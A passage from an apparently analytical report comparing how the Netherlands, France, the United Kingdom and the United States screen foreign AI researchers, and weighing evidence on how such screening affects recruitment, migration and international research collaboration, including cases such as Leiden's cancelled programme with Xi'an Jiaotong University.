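The second Trump administration has changed the visa rules more than the research-security rules. In May 2025 the State Department stopped scheduling new interviews for student visas. It resumed in June but required applicants to make their social media accounts public for review, and in December it extended these checks to H-1B applicants. Officers look for hostility towards the United States, among other things, and such hostility has little to do with what an applicant might learn in an AI lab.

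In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively" revoke the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. President Trump soon softened this position, and in August he spoke of admitting 600,000 Chinese students. The State Department said that month that it had revoked more than 6,000 student visas, mostly because the holders had overstayed or broken the law, so the figure does not measure research-security screening.

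In June 2025 a US presidential proclamation suspended almost all entry by Iranian citizens, including students. A second proclamation in December kept the ban and added more countries. European universities that consider Iranian AI researchers case by case are now much more open to them than American universities are.

In August 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security proposed admitting foreign students for at most four years at a time, instead of for as long as their studies last. An American PhD often takes five or six years, so many candidates would have to apply for an extension and undergo another check. In September 2025 President Trump required employers, including universities, to pay $100,000 for each new H-1B petition for someone outside the country. The requirement was set to last twelve months unless extended, and a federal judge upheld it in December 2025.

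The fee is the same for a Norwegian and a graduate of a Chinese military university, so it is not a security measure. But few departments can add $100,000 to the cost of a postdoc, so the fee may keep out more researchers than a background check that most people pass.

The most far-reaching proposal in Congress was the SAFE Research Act. It would have denied federal research money to scientists who had worked with certain institutions in China and other rival countries in the previous five years, and joint papers could have counted as such work. The House included it in its version of the yearly defence bill in September 2025, but negotiators removed it before the bill became law in December. The DETERRENT Act, which the House passed in March 2025, would make universities report more of their foreign gifts and contracts, but it also needs the Senate's approval. Unlike ATAS, neither bill provided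 for a central office to approve individual researchers.

### Why nationality divides the systems

The British and American governments openly use nationality as a screening criterion. ATAS exempts 38 nationalities, Proclamation 10043 applies only to Chinese citizens, and the deemed export rules depend on the researcher's country of citizenship or permanent residence. The Dutch government concluded from legal advice that a screening law may not select people by nationality.

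The difference arises partly from where governments put the check. ATAS is part of the immigration rules, and British equality law lets ministers distinguish between nationalities in immigration matters. American courts give the president wide freedom to decide which foreigners may enter. The Dutch government could not rely on its immigration rules in this way, and it must treat citizens of other EU countries much like its own, an obligation the United Kingdom no longer has.

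Filtering by nationality makes screening AI researchers manageable, but also less fair and less precise. The British list of subjects is at least as broad as the Dutch one and has no exemption for basic research, but most people who would otherwise need a certificate, including British and EU citizens, do not have to apply. The Dutch government does not filter by nationality, so it has to narrow the list of technologies instead, which its experts struggled to do.

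Screening by nationality delays some low-risk researchers and misses some higher-risk ones. An Indian mathematician with no military ties has to wait six weeks for a certificate, while a German with a second post at a Chinese military university does not need one. Checking past affiliations would treat both more sensibly, but it would require screening researchers from countries that are now exempt.

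The refusal numbers in the table cannot be used to rank the systems by strictness. The Dutch taskforce assesses everyone in certain departments, ATAS assesses only people of non-exempt nationalities, and the American figure is a count of refusals without the number of applicants.

| | Netherlands | France | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The university; a government taskforce also assesses people under enhanced supervision | The university, which must follow a negative opinion from the ministry | The foreign ministry | Consular officers for visas; mainly the Commerce Department for deemed exports |
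| Trigger | The university's own policy, or entry to a designated department | Access to a restricted zone | Research in a listed subject, or a listed taught master's | A visa application, or access to controlled technology |
| Use of nationality | Not a formal criterion | French citizens need approval too | 38 nationalities are exempt | Proclamation 10043 covers only Chinese citizens; deemed exports depend on citizenship or permanent residence |
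| Time limit | None for universities; the taskforce took 2.8 weeks on average in 2024 | Two months, after which silence counts as a negative opinion | A target of 30 working days | No binding limit for visa security reviews |
| Appeal | No special appeal against a university's rejection | To the university, the ministry or an administrative court | By email to the office that refused | Courts rarely review visa refusals; the Commerce Department hears appeals on licences |
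| Known refusals | 15 refusals or warnings in 2,019 taskforce cases, 2019–2024; no national total for universities | No national total | 1,343 of 29,713 decisions in 2025 | Almost 2,000 visa refusals under Proclamation 10043 in fiscal 2021 |

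## Effects on the recruitment and movement of AI researchers

A university can lose researchers because of screening in four ways, and measuring each requires different data. Refusal counts alone do not show how many researchers a university or country loses.

| Effect | What happens | Data that would show it | What European institutions publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The university or the state turns the candidate down | Decisions by field, background and stage of hiring | Some counts, such as those from Aarhus, Delft and the British government, but not for AI separately |
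| Delay | The candidate takes another job while waiting | Dates of offers and decisions, and reasons for withdrawing | Some average or target waiting times |
| Deterrence | The candidate never applies | Applications over time, compared with a similar group that faces no screening | Very little, although universities hold the application records |
| Departure | A researcher already there leaves | Career histories before and after a change in policy | Staff and residence-permit statistics by nationality, usually without reasons for leaving |

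Even a complete count of refusals would overstate the loss, because the university usually gives the position to someone else. It then loses only the difference between its first and second choice. That difference may be small in a field with many good applicants, but an AI group that needs someone who can train large models may have no other suitable applicant.

### Chinese students who avoided the United States

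The best evidence on deterrence comes from the United States. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) studies what happened to scientific careers as US–China relations worsened after 2016. It uses CVs from ORCID, a website where academics record their education and jobs. The main sample contains 129,204 people who started a doctorate in science, engineering or health between 2008 and 2019.

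Chinese universities improved quickly in those years, so a fall in the number of Chinese students going abroad would prove little by itself. The researchers therefore used difference-in-differences, measuring how much the share of ethnically Chinese students choosing an American university changed after 2016 and subtracting the change among all other students. They adjusted for starting year, field and the country of the previous degree. Before 2016 the two groups had followed similar trends.

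After 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 3.5 percentage points less likely to enrol in the United States, a relative fall of 15% given that about 24% of the whole sample enrolled there. The fall was 5.7 points among students from top-ranked universities. Flynn and colleagues estimate very roughly that US-China tensions kept 5,760 Chinese students from starting an American doctorate between 2016 and 2019.

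These students became 2.2 percentage points more likely to choose an English-speaking country other than the United States. The rise for the United Kingdom alone was 0.9 points. They did not become more likely to enroll at a Chinese university. The main estimates do not cover continental Europe as a destination, so they do not show whether Dutch or German universities gained students.

One weakness in the data is that an algorithm inferred ethnicity from names. Another is that people with an ORCID profile publish more than those without one, so the results apply best to fairly successful researchers. These are also the researchers universities most want to recruit.

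### Fear or formal rules

The American government did not refuse more visas to Chinese students in 2016, relative to other foreign students. Flynn and colleagues think the fall in Chinese student numbers is better explained by a chilling effect, in which students stayed away because they expected hostility.

The study's strongest evidence is the difference between states. Visa rules are the same across the United States, but enrolment of ethnically Chinese students fell only at universities in Republican-leaning states, where anti-Chinese sentiment was reputedly stronger. Two universities also supplied application records. Chinese applications for doctoral programmes fell by about a third relative to other foreign applications at the one in a Republican-leaning state, but not at the one in a Democratic-leaning state. With only one university of each kind, something particular to either could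 explain the difference, but the result is consistent with the enrolment data.

Ethnically Chinese students who had never studied in China also became 2.3 points less likely to enrol, compared with 3.9 points for those who had. A rule about Chinese military universities would not have affected most of the first group.

The timing of the decline is less convincing. It began with students who started in 2016, most of whom had applied the winter before, well ahead of Donald Trump's election. It grew to about five points by 2018, when the US government shortened some Chinese students' visas and started the China Initiative. Fear probably explains much of the decline, but the study cannot fully separate its effect from that of these formal measures.

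### Researchers already in the United States

The same study followed 50,890 people who graduated in the United States. After 2016, ethnically Chinese graduates became 3.6 percentage points less likely to take their first job there, a relative fall of 4%. Some went to other English-speaking countries instead. The effect is much smaller than that on enrolment, perhaps because people who have spent years in a country have more reasons to stay.

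Flynn and colleagues studied established researchers, comparing 45,177 ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States with 228,139 others who had similar publication records. After 2016, the Chinese group stopped publishing at a 10% higher rate, and those who continued published about 8% less. However, scientists who stop publishing have not necessarily left the country. A machine-learning researcher, for example, may stop publishing after joining a company in the United States.

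Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, used the affiliations on 2.3 million papers to track scientists' returns to China. By 2018, four to five times as many junior scientists were returning each year as in 2005–2010. By 2021, it was five to six times as many, except in the life sciences. The increase sped up after the China Initiative began, but most of it had happened before. The study had no comparison group, so it does not show how much of the later increase the initiative caused.

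Song-Chun Zhu, who directed a computer-vision centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, was one of those who returned to China. He announced the move in 2019 and became dean of the AI institute at Peking University. Chinese social media users widely shared an article thanking Trump for sending such scientists back.

Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 61% had thought about leaving the country and 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying again. Computer scientists and engineers were among the most likely to want to avoid applying.

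The survey is good evidence of widespread fear, but not of how many people will leave. People who felt threatened were probably more likely to answer, particularly as the survey was for an advocacy group founded after the arrest of Gang Chen, the MIT engineer. The researchers warn that the results may exaggerate the harm. They also note that only a very small share of Chinese-American scientists have returned to China, and that 89% of respondents wanted to contribute to American science.

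### Studying a visa ban or a clearance scheme

Proclamation 10043, the American entry ban on some graduates of Chinese institutions with military links, is closer to European screening because it concerns a person's past affiliations. It took effect in 2020, after the period covered by the enrolment study. No study appears to have isolated its effect on enrolment, which would be difficult because the pandemic closed consulates at about the same time. The research centre CSET estimated how many students the ban could block under various definitions of "military-civil fusion", but this estimate does not show how many others the ban deterred.

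The ban can also remove people who already have a place. The PIE News described a PhD student who visited family in China and could not get a visa to return, so she had to continue her doctorate remotely. A refusal like this does more damage than one before hiring, because the research group has already spent years training the person.

The British clearance scheme, ATAS, offers another possible test. It began to cover university employees in May 2021, so researchers could compare arrivals from exempt and non-exempt countries before and after that date. But EU citizens, who are exempt, had lost their right to move freely to the United Kingdom a few months earlier, and the pandemic was still disrupting travel. A simple comparison would not separate the effect of ATAS from the effects of these other changes.

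The American study shows that the United Kingdom attracted more ethnically Chinese doctoral students after 2016. Some of them already needed an ATAS certificate, which suggests that a clearance procedure does not deter everyone if the alternative seems less welcoming. At the time, though, the scheme dealt only with weapons of mass destruction, so many AI students would not have needed a certificate.

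### Where AI workers are moving

The most detailed recent figures for Europe come from *Talent in, Talent out* (2026), by the Berlin think tank Interface. It compares April 2024 with September 2025, using public professional profiles collected by the company Revelio Labs. A language model identified about 1.6 million AI workers among 616 million profiles and sorted them by how technical their work was. In a test on 100 profiles, the model put 80% in the right category. Interface used the country of a person's first degree as a proxy for origin.

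| First degree from | Working in | Share of AI workforce, 2024 | Share, 2025 | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | France | 6.2% | 4.5% | −27% |
| China | United States | 10.6% | 7.7% | −27% |
| China | Singapore | 15.3% | 10.8% | −29% |
| India | European Union | 7.7% | 8.3% | +8% |
| India | Ireland | 21.9% | 29.8% | +36% |
| India | United States | 15.6% | 19.0% | +22% |

The share of Chinese-trained workers fell in every major destination that Interface covered. The relative fall was almost the same in France, the United States and Singapore, which treat Chinese researchers very differently, and European university screening cannot explain the fall in Singapore. A common cause, such as better jobs in China or a change in which Chinese workers keep a public profile, seems more likely than research security. A share can also fall while the number of people rises, if other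 groups grow faster.

The figures cover the whole AI workforce, most of which works outside universities, so even a large effect of university screening might barely show up in them.

The Netherlands has the most AI researchers and engineers per inhabitant in the EU. Science|Business' *Germany, Netherlands and Italy gain AI researchers, France loses out* reports that their number rose by 87% in a year. The number rose by 65% in Germany and fell by 45% in France. Migration alone is very unlikely to have caused such large changes. New graduates, career changes and updated profiles also affect the figures, and the article warns that the method may explain some of the changes.

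Stanford's AI index uses data from Zeki, a firm that counts AI authors and inventors outside China. According to ThePrint, Zeki found 48,520 of them in Germany, whereas Interface counted just over 17,000 AI researchers and engineers there. ETV Bharat reports from the same index that Germany had a small net outflow in 2025. The outflow and the German growth figure could both be right, since a country can train more AI researchers than it loses, but the growth figure does not measure migration.

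The balance of movement between Europe and the United States seems to have shifted towards Europe. In January 2026 Euronews still described a substantial net loss of senior AI professionals from Europe, based partly on a 2024 report. Interface now finds more AI workers moving from the United States to Europe than the other way. Science|Business reports the same reversal for tech workers in general, but by a very small margin. Movement has slowed in both directions, but more so towards the United States.

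### Other reasons to come or stay away

American policy is probably helping European universities recruit. New international enrolment at American colleges fell by 17% in autumn 2025, according to Higher Ed Dive, and AAU, an association of research universities, reports a 12% fall in international graduate enrolment. Some of these students will have applied to Europe instead. A Dutch university's screening could therefore deter many Chinese applicants even as its total applications rise.

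AI specialists and researchers are also moving less in general. BCG's *Top Talent Tracker, Q2 2026* (2026) found that moves by AI specialists fell by 12% between 2024 and 2025, and moves by researchers fell by 19%. A university that lost a tenth of its foreign applicants in that period might have done no worse than average.

In the Netherlands, Dick Schoof's government cut spending on higher education while preparing the screening bill. Fewer positions mean fewer foreign recruits, whatever the security policy. Dutch governments have also tried to limit the number of international students and the amount of teaching in English, mainly in bachelor's programmes. These efforts may also discourage researchers, and over time they could leave fewer foreign graduates in the country to apply for PhD positions.

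Pay matters particularly in AI. A Dutch PhD candidate starts on about €3,000 a month before tax, while Interface puts the median salary of an American software professional at $131,450 a year. Someone who turns down a PhD for a company job may mention the security check as an annoyance, but would quite possibly have taken the job anyway.

China has also become a more attractive place to work. It offers returning scientists money, status and capable assistants, and returns were rising long before the United States or Europe tightened their rules. Over a longer period, Chinese applications to Europe could fall even without screening.

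The overall trend in applications is therefore weak evidence about the effect of screening. Comparing groups of applicants to the same university would be more useful. Pay, budget cuts and American visa rules affect Chinese applicants for AI PhDs whether or not their last university had military ties, so if applications from graduates of military-linked universities fell much more than those from other Chinese graduates, screening would be the likely reason. If applications from both groups fell more in the screened departments than in the others, the checks were probably deterring people they were not meant for.

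### Do waiting times lose candidates?

*Zware lasten, schijn van veiligheid* (2025), Dutch universities' joint response to the screening bill, called a four-week delay very problematic and an eight-week delay unworkable. It warned that top researchers with offers from several countries might go elsewhere. DutchNews.nl's *Universities warn student screening will hurt their reputation* (2025) reported that the universities expected around 20,000 screenings a year, mostly between May and September, compared with the government's estimate of 8,000. Such a peak would have made delays more likely.

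The universities did not say how many candidates they had already lost because of delays. Their strongest statements concerned the start of the academic year on 1 September, which is a fixed deadline for master's students but not for most researchers. The narrower plan may not cover students, which would remove much of this problem.

They also warned that finding a candidate, securing funding and arranging a residence permit could take up to six months with screening. The screening itself would normally have taken eight weeks at most, so most of that time would be needed even without it.

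If an AI group offers a PhD position to a candidate in Beijing on 1 April, to start on 1 September, and submits the screening application the same day, the decision is due by 29 April, or by 27 May with the full extension. Both dates leave at least three months for the move, so the wait need not delay the research, especially if the university offers a conditional contract and starts the residence permit process in the meantime.

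The Dutch university could still lose the candidate. Many American doctoral programmes ask applicants to accept or decline an offer by 15 April, so someone with a place in the United States would have to choose before the Dutch decision arrives. A candidate who is almost certain to pass the screening might risk waiting. One with a degree from a university that also does military research would be wise to accept the American offer, unless the US visa is also in doubt.

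Waiting is a bigger problem for a postdoc on a one-year project, because eight weeks is about 15% of the contract. Grants also often have a fixed start date.

The universities are probably right about candidates with competing offers and about short projects, but they overstated the problem for ordinary PhD positions. A reliable answer within two or three weeks would solve most of the problem. The Dutch sanctions taskforce has achieved that on average, though it handles far fewer applications. A university could also test the claim with little effort by recording when candidates withdraw and asking them why.

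### How far the American findings apply to Europe

The 15% fall in enrolment measures the combined response to hostile rhetoric, prosecutions and visa measures, in a period before the United States had a broad ban on people with certain affiliations. It is therefore not an estimate of the effect of screening, and it does not apply to the Netherlands or Denmark.

Deterrence is probably weaker in Europe, which has had nothing like the China Initiative. In the American survey, 84% of those who planned to avoid federal grants feared legal liability for mistakes in forms and disclosures. AI researchers in Europe have little comparable reason for fear, so the American findings on departure are the least relevant to Europe.

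The effect may well be in the same direction, though. Ethnically Chinese students reacted to a hostile climate even when they had no ties to China, and those from the best universities reacted most, presumably because they had other options. A European university that seems to suspect every Chinese applicant could lose strong candidates who would have passed its checks. Publishing clear criteria might limit this.

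Refusal may matter more in Europe than it did in the American study. Aarhus turned down about nine per cent of the people it screened, all of whom had ties to high-risk countries. The Dutch universities say some departments already favour candidates who are less likely to cause problems with screening. Counts of people refused by security teams or deterred from applying will not include candidates who lose jobs this way.

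Dutch universities say that some of the researchers they reject then get jobs at other European institutions with milder policies. The Netherlands loses these researchers, but Europe does not. If every European country adopted the Dutch standard, they would have to leave Europe or give up research, so Europe as a whole would lose more researchers to screening even if no university became stricter than Delft is now.

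## Effects on international research collaboration

Researchers can collaborate without changing jobs, so a PhD candidate in Amsterdam can write a paper with someone in Beijing whom no European university has screened. Joint papers are easier to count than people who chose not to apply, because authors list their employers.

### Joint AI papers up to 2021

*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) covers almost two million AI articles published between 1990 and 2021, collected from OpenAlex, an open database of research papers. It counts a paper as a collaboration between two countries if the paper has authors at institutions in both.

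Countries that publish a lot have many joint papers with everyone, so raw counts are a poor measure of how closely two countries collaborate. In 2021 France wrote 198 AI papers with Italy and 52 with Tunisia, but those 52 were almost 15% of Tunisia's joint papers, while the 198 were about 5% of Italy's. The researchers therefore compared each pair's actual count with an estimate of what it would be if every country kept its total number of joint papers but found its partners at random.

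The number of joint US-Chinese papers grew between 2000 and 2021 but fell increasingly below the estimate. The gap began to widen in the 2000s, long before the China Initiative started in 2018, so the recent security rules cannot have caused it, although they may have added to it.

Over the same two decades, Germany and the United Kingdom moved closer to the United States and away from China in AI research, while France, Italy and the Netherlands moved closer to both. The Netherlands was still strengthening its ties with China before it planned unusually broad screening.

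These figures stop before most of the European rules began. The Dutch national guidelines date from January 2022 and the EU recommendation from May 2024. There seems to be no comparable count of AI papers co-written by researchers in Europe and China after 2021, so it is too early to say whether the rules changed the trend.

Joint AI papers by researchers in the United States and China roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021 but grew by only 2.1% in 2021, the slowest growth of the period, according to Stanford's AI index, cited in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026). The paper also reports that the share of machine-learning papers with authors in more than one country fell between 2020 and 2024, and links this to less work between the United States and China. The slowdown followed the American investigations, but it also coincided with the pandemic, when researchers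 could hardly visit each other.

### A smaller share of a larger total

A falling share of joint papers is easy to misread. In *The Securitization of Science*, Wagner (2026) used the Scopus database to track China's research output in all fields. The last two rows of this table are calculated from her totals.

| China's publications | 2018 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 604,000 | 1,310,000 | +117% |
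| Without foreign co-authors | 464,000 | 1,080,000 | +133% |
| With foreign co-authors | about 140,000 | about 230,000 | about +64% |
| Share with foreign co-authors | 23% | 18% | −5 percentage points |

Chinese researchers wrote many more papers with foreigners in 2025 than in 2018. The share fell because they wrote even more without them.

Wagner found that the decline tended to be smaller in sensitive fields, roughly the opposite of what one would expect if security rules were driving it. Between 2018 and 2022, the share fell in all 20 fields she could analyse, but by only 2.7 percentage points in engineering, compared with 17.3 in psychology. Computer science also had one of the smallest declines. She argues that researchers gave up ties of little scientific value and kept the ones they needed, even when the rules made these more troublesome.

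That is plausible, but the data also fit other explanations. Chinese medical research grew very fast, which lowers the foreign share even if no collaborations end. A field that starts with a high share also has more percentage points to lose. Wagner doesn't estimate a causal effect, and her division of fields into high, medium and low dual-use risk is coarse.

She also compared the titles and abstracts of about 4,000 computer science papers from 2014–2017 with 5,000 from 2019–2023, all with authors in China. Security-sensitive words became rarer in these papers but more common in computer science worldwide. The results are preliminary, and the authors may have changed topics. But if they kept the topic and changed the description, a university that screens project proposals for worrying words will miss some of the projects it most wants to find.

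### American investigations and researchers' output

Studies of individual scientists give better evidence of cause and effect. In August 2018 the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, wrote to universities about undisclosed foreign funding. By July 2021 the known investigations had involved 214 scientists at at least 93 institutions, and 90% of the cases concerned money or activities in China.

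In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) studied how the investigations affected the much larger group of scientists who had worked with China, whether or not they had been investigated themselves. They identified 35,140 heads of life sciences research groups who had written at least one paper with someone in China between 2010 and 2014. The comparison group was 78,086 others who had worked with foreign partners but not with China. They used difference-in-differences to compare the groups before and after 2018, adjusting for earlier productivity and Asian heritage.

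Scientists with Chinese partners published about 2% fewer life-science papers than they otherwise would have, and citations to their papers fell by about 10%. They and the comparison group had followed similar trends before 2018, and the gap opened in 2019, before the pandemic. Jia and colleagues could not tell whether citations fell because the papers were worse or because others had become reluctant to cite them.

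The scientists also wrote fewer papers with researchers in China and did not make up for this with partners elsewhere. Interviews with 12 scientists help explain why. Some had relied on laboratories and equipment in China, or recruited students through their partners there. Several had changed their research topics, and two feared that they had done their best work with the colleagues they were now avoiding.

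Losing collaborators would probably harm an AI group more than losing access to equipment, since it can often run its experiments remotely. The loss might therefore be smaller in AI than in the life sciences, or larger if the Chinese partner has skills that are hard to find elsewhere. The life-science figures can't show which is true.

*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) covers science, technology, engineering and mathematics more broadly. The study matched 6,926 American-based scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues between 2009 and 2013 to 13,685 similar scientists who had worked only with other countries. After 2018, the first group received 17.5% less federal research money a year than the second. The first group's total funding fell by 10.8%, though this estimate is less certain.

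By the end of 2021, 92% of the scientists with Chinese partners were still publishing, compared with 95% of the others. Many of those still publishing had changed topics, which on average reduced their loss of funding but did not help early-career scientists or those of Asian descent. The data cover only awarded grants, so they do not show whether agencies rejected these scientists' applications or the scientists stopped applying. In the survey of Chinese-origin scientists in the United States, many wanted to avoid federal grants, which suggests that at least some stopped applying.

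Two of the four researchers work at Xi'an Jiaotong University, whose own foreign partnerships are in dispute. This is a reason for other teams to repeat the analysis, although its results are in the same direction as those of Jia and colleagues.

Flynn and colleagues found that scientists in China began to cite American research much less, while Americans cited Chinese research about as much as before. The restrictions on contact did not prevent scientists in either country from reading the other's published work.

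As with recruitment, the effects are probably smaller in Europe, but a researcher in Delft may also drop a permitted project to avoid trouble.

### Nearly 3,000 papers with the Chinese military

The case for tightening the rules also relied on joint papers. In 2022 a group of European journalists from outlets including the Dutch platform Follow the Money and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws examined 350,000 scientific publications. They found 2,994 that European universities had written with Chinese military universities since 2000, according to NL Times' *European universities partnered with Chinese military on 3,000 studies in two decades*.

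British universities took part in 1,389 of these studies, German ones in 349 and Dutch ones in 288. The National University of Defense Technology, which answers directly to China's military leadership, took part in 2,210, or almost three-quarters. According to RTL Nieuws, the collaboration covered knowledge for weapons, drones, robotics, unmanned vehicles and semiconductors. The published totals do not include a separate count of papers about AI.

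The papers make up less than 1% of those the journalists examined. This is reassuring about European research as a whole, but a small share can still do harm if it includes the work the Chinese armed forces most needed.

Joint authorship proves that researchers at a European university and a Chinese military university put their names to the same work, so it is much firmer evidence than a general warning from an intelligence service. It does not prove that the European side taught the Chinese side anything, since the know-how may have gone the other way, or that an army used the results. Anyone can read the paper, so the security concern is mainly about what the co-authors learned from each other while writing it. A count of joint papers also misses people who learn a great deal in Europe but publish nothing with their hosts.

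Danny Pronk, a defence expert at the Clingendael Institute, a Dutch think tank, told RTL Nieuws he feared that vital knowledge had already leaked. The count makes that fear reasonable but doesn't confirm it. It does show that universities had been careless, because anyone who read the authors' addresses could have seen that one of the partners belonged to an army.

### Telling risky collaboration from harmless

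Research security policy is supposed to reduce joint work that could strengthen a foreign military without reducing other collaboration. A fall in joint papers on drone guidance with the National University of Defense Technology would therefore be a success, but it would be harmful if researchers also published fewer papers on tumour detection with an ordinary hospital in Shanghai.

The American studies mostly measured the harm to research. Jia and colleagues studied the life sciences, where some research is dangerous but most has no military use, and found losses at most institutions and well beyond fields related to national security. Li and colleagues found larger funding losses in "high-risk" fields such as nanotechnology and electronics. This is not clear evidence of better targeting, because they defined high-risk fields as those with many scientists who stopped publishing. A field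 could therefore qualify because the tensions had already hit it hard, whether or not its research was dangerous.

Field totals such as Wagner's can't distinguish the two kinds of collaboration either. Computer science could keep nearly all its joint papers with China while losing the few military ones, as the policy intends, or it could keep the military ones and lose some of the others.

A better test would repeat the journalists' count of joint papers with Chinese military universities for every year and compare it with the same European departments' joint papers with civilian Chinese universities. If papers with military universities fell sharply after 2022 and papers with civilian ones did not, the rules would have worked roughly as planned. If both fell together, departments would probably be avoiding China in general. The test would still count harmless papers with military universities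 as risky, but it would be far more informative than a total.

The Dutch universities of Eindhoven and Maastricht recently cut ties with the "Seven Sons of National Defence", seven leading Chinese universities that work closely with the army. Bergshoeff (2026), in *Kennisveiligheid*, cites Follow the Money's finding that more than half of the Chinese universities' budget goes to research with military uses. Other Dutch universities recognise the risk and say they are careful, but have not banned such collaboration.

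A ban on collaboration with seven listed Chinese universities is easy to apply and does not affect collaboration with hundreds of others, but it also ends harmless projects at the seven. It does not settle how to treat universities that have some defence ties but are not on the list, such as Xi'an Jiaotong.

### Leiden's plan with Xi'an Jiaotong University

Leiden University wanted to offer three joint bachelor's programmes with Xi'an Jiaotong University, in mathematics, computer science, and data science and artificial intelligence. According to Sleutelstad's *Universiteit Leiden ziet af van onderwijssamenwerking op Hainan* (2026), 200 Chinese students a year would have spent one year in Leiden and the rest of the programme on the island of Hainan, earning a full degree from both universities. The first group might have arrived in 2029.

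Leiden University had reasons to trust its partner, Xi'an Jiaotong University. In March, it celebrated ten years of cooperation, during which 18 doctoral candidates had joined a shared PhD track, on subjects such as language evolution and molecular biology (Leiden University, 2026). It described Xi'an Jiaotong as one of China's leading research universities and expected the partnership to bring joint supervision, new doctoral positions and access to funding. The two universities had also discussed a joint research centre for AI and data science (Leiden University, *A rapidly developing international friendship*, 2017).

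Many staff objected, and the newspaper NRC reported their concerns in mid-November 2026. They feared students would get access to sensitive European datasets, and mathematicians worried about new work in cryptography. The Australian think tank ASPI says Xi'an Jiaotong has close ties with Chinese defence companies. Staff also thought the plan was mainly about money. Each student would have paid €19,200 for the year, so a full group of 200 would have brought in about €3.8 million.

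Other objections were unrelated to security. Mare's *Samenwerking met China plotseling afgeblazen* reports that the plan would have added 50 third-year students each to mathematics and computer science, and 100 to data science. The third year of the mathematics programme, which was taught in Dutch, would almost have doubled in size. Staff doubted that the new students would be at the same level as their Dutch classmates, and complained that the faculty had rushed the plan through. Some student assistants considered a strike.

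The two universities dropped the plan on 20 November, three days after the NRC report that Mare describes. Leiden's spokesperson said that substantive, strategic and administrative considerations had played a part, including the concerns of staff and students, and that the newspaper's report had not been decisive. The universities have not ruled out considering joint teaching again later.

The security objection was weak for ordinary lectures, because third-year mathematics is in textbooks. It was stronger for thesis projects, where a student might work with unpublished methods or restricted data. Leiden could have kept the visiting students off these projects, but that would have been harder to organise with 200 newcomers a year than with five. State screening would probably not have helped, since the 2025 bill exempted most bachelor's students and the narrower version may exempt all students.

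Leiden gave several reasons for the cancellation, so it cannot be attributed to research security alone. Some of the hundreds of abandoned Dutch collaborations and applications that NOS counted may also have had problems besides research security.

Radboud University's advisory committee recommended suspending institutional cooperation with 13 Chinese partners and refusing students with China Scholarship Council scholarships, according to Vox magazine's *Universiteit Leiden ziet na kritiek af van samenwerking met Chinese universiteit* (2026). The university's board expects to decide in 2027. The advice on partners concerns agreements between institutions, so individual researchers in Nijmegen could presumably still write papers with colleagues at those 13 universities.

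## Whether screening prevents knowledge from leaking

Universities and governments accept lost applicants and abandoned papers because they expect screening to keep sensitive knowledge out of the wrong hands. For that to happen, four things have to be true in the same case:

1. Someone who would pass on damaging knowledge applies for a position that requires a check.
2. The check reveals the risk.
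3. Refusing the person keeps the knowledge away from the state that wants it.
4. That state has no easier way to get it.

Some of the people screening is meant to stop do apply. For example, a scientist from a Chinese air force university took a doctorate on hypersonic aircraft in the Netherlands. But none of the cases the Dutch intelligence services have disclosed involves AI. A state can also learn from people who are never screened, such as a co-author abroad or someone who joined the research group years before screening began.

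### What applicants can leave out

The air force graduate's CV alone would have raised concern. Someone who hides such a past is harder to detect. RAND Europe looked at this kind of fraud in its comparison of four countries, which the Dutch education minister sent to parliament with her letter of November 2026.

RAND found that researchers and students can easily falsify a CV by leaving out ties to certain universities or military projects, according to Cursor's *fraud complicates screening at universities* (2026). Some also forge diplomas. The fraud is difficult to detect if a foreign government helps with it. RAND concluded that universities lack the expertise to do all the screening themselves.

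Omissions from a CV are harder to detect than forged diplomas, which a university can check with the institution that supposedly issued them. An applicant can leave out a year at a military institute and extend the dates of the previous job to cover it. The University of Copenhagen's security unit regularly finds omissions from CVs, and a search for the applicant's publications may reveal the old affiliation. But such a search works poorly for applicants who have a common name or whose military work was never published.

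*Aan de poort* (Blom, de Boer and van Vugt, 2025) examines which documents Dutch institutions verify. The researchers held twelve interviews, many with groups, at universities and other knowledge institutions, speaking mainly to personnel advisers, admissions staff, lawyers and knowledge-security staff. They also had eleven exchanges with public and sector bodies, including the immigration service and the border police.

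Several organisations check a foreign researcher's identity. A consulate may take fingerprints, border police inspect the passport, and the employer has to see it when the person starts work. The researcher's history gets far less attention. When someone applies, institutions verify diplomas only occasionally, when they have doubts, and almost never verify CVs. Some hire a company to screen certain new employees before they start. The university gives the immigration service very little information about the person, and the service doesn't need the CV.

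The institutions said they trust CVs because they already know many of the people they hire and because they expect an interview to expose anyone who lies about their qualifications. An interview tests well whether someone can do machine learning, but it reveals little about where they learned it, since a graduate of a military university can explain neural networks as well as anyone else. Personal acquaintance is more useful, but it helps least with a newcomer from a university that nobody in the group has visited.

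Master's applicants face stricter checks on their diplomas. Some institutions ask for certified copies or use a Chinese verification service. Blom and colleagues note that the Chinese education ministry runs this service. The service can expose a student who bought a fake degree, but it offers little protection if the Chinese state helps with the deception.

None of the institutions knew of a case of identity or document fraud that mattered for knowledge security, but they hardly ever check the documents in which it would appear, so this is weak reassurance. Dialogic, the firm that carried out the study, says it is uncertain whether institutions look hard enough for people acting on behalf of another country.

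Blom and colleagues suggest that Justis, the agency that was to do the state screening, could start from the file the university has already built, and rely on existing identity checks or a lighter remote one instead of seeing every applicant in person. This would save time, but if an applicant left something out and the university didn't notice, it would also be missing from the file Justis received. RAND's recommendations address this problem more directly. Bergshoeff reports that RAND wants universities, the government and others involved to share more information, check people at several points in time and work with the rest of Europe. If someone sent different versions of their CV to Delft and Munich, for example, comparing them could reveal an omission that neither university would notice alone.

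### How often a flag would be wrong

Even a fairly accurate check will mostly flag harmless people if dangerous ones are rare. The Dutch government expected 8,000 screenings a year under the 2025 bill, though the Dutch universities considered that estimate poorly substantiated and probably much too low. The other numbers in this example are invented.

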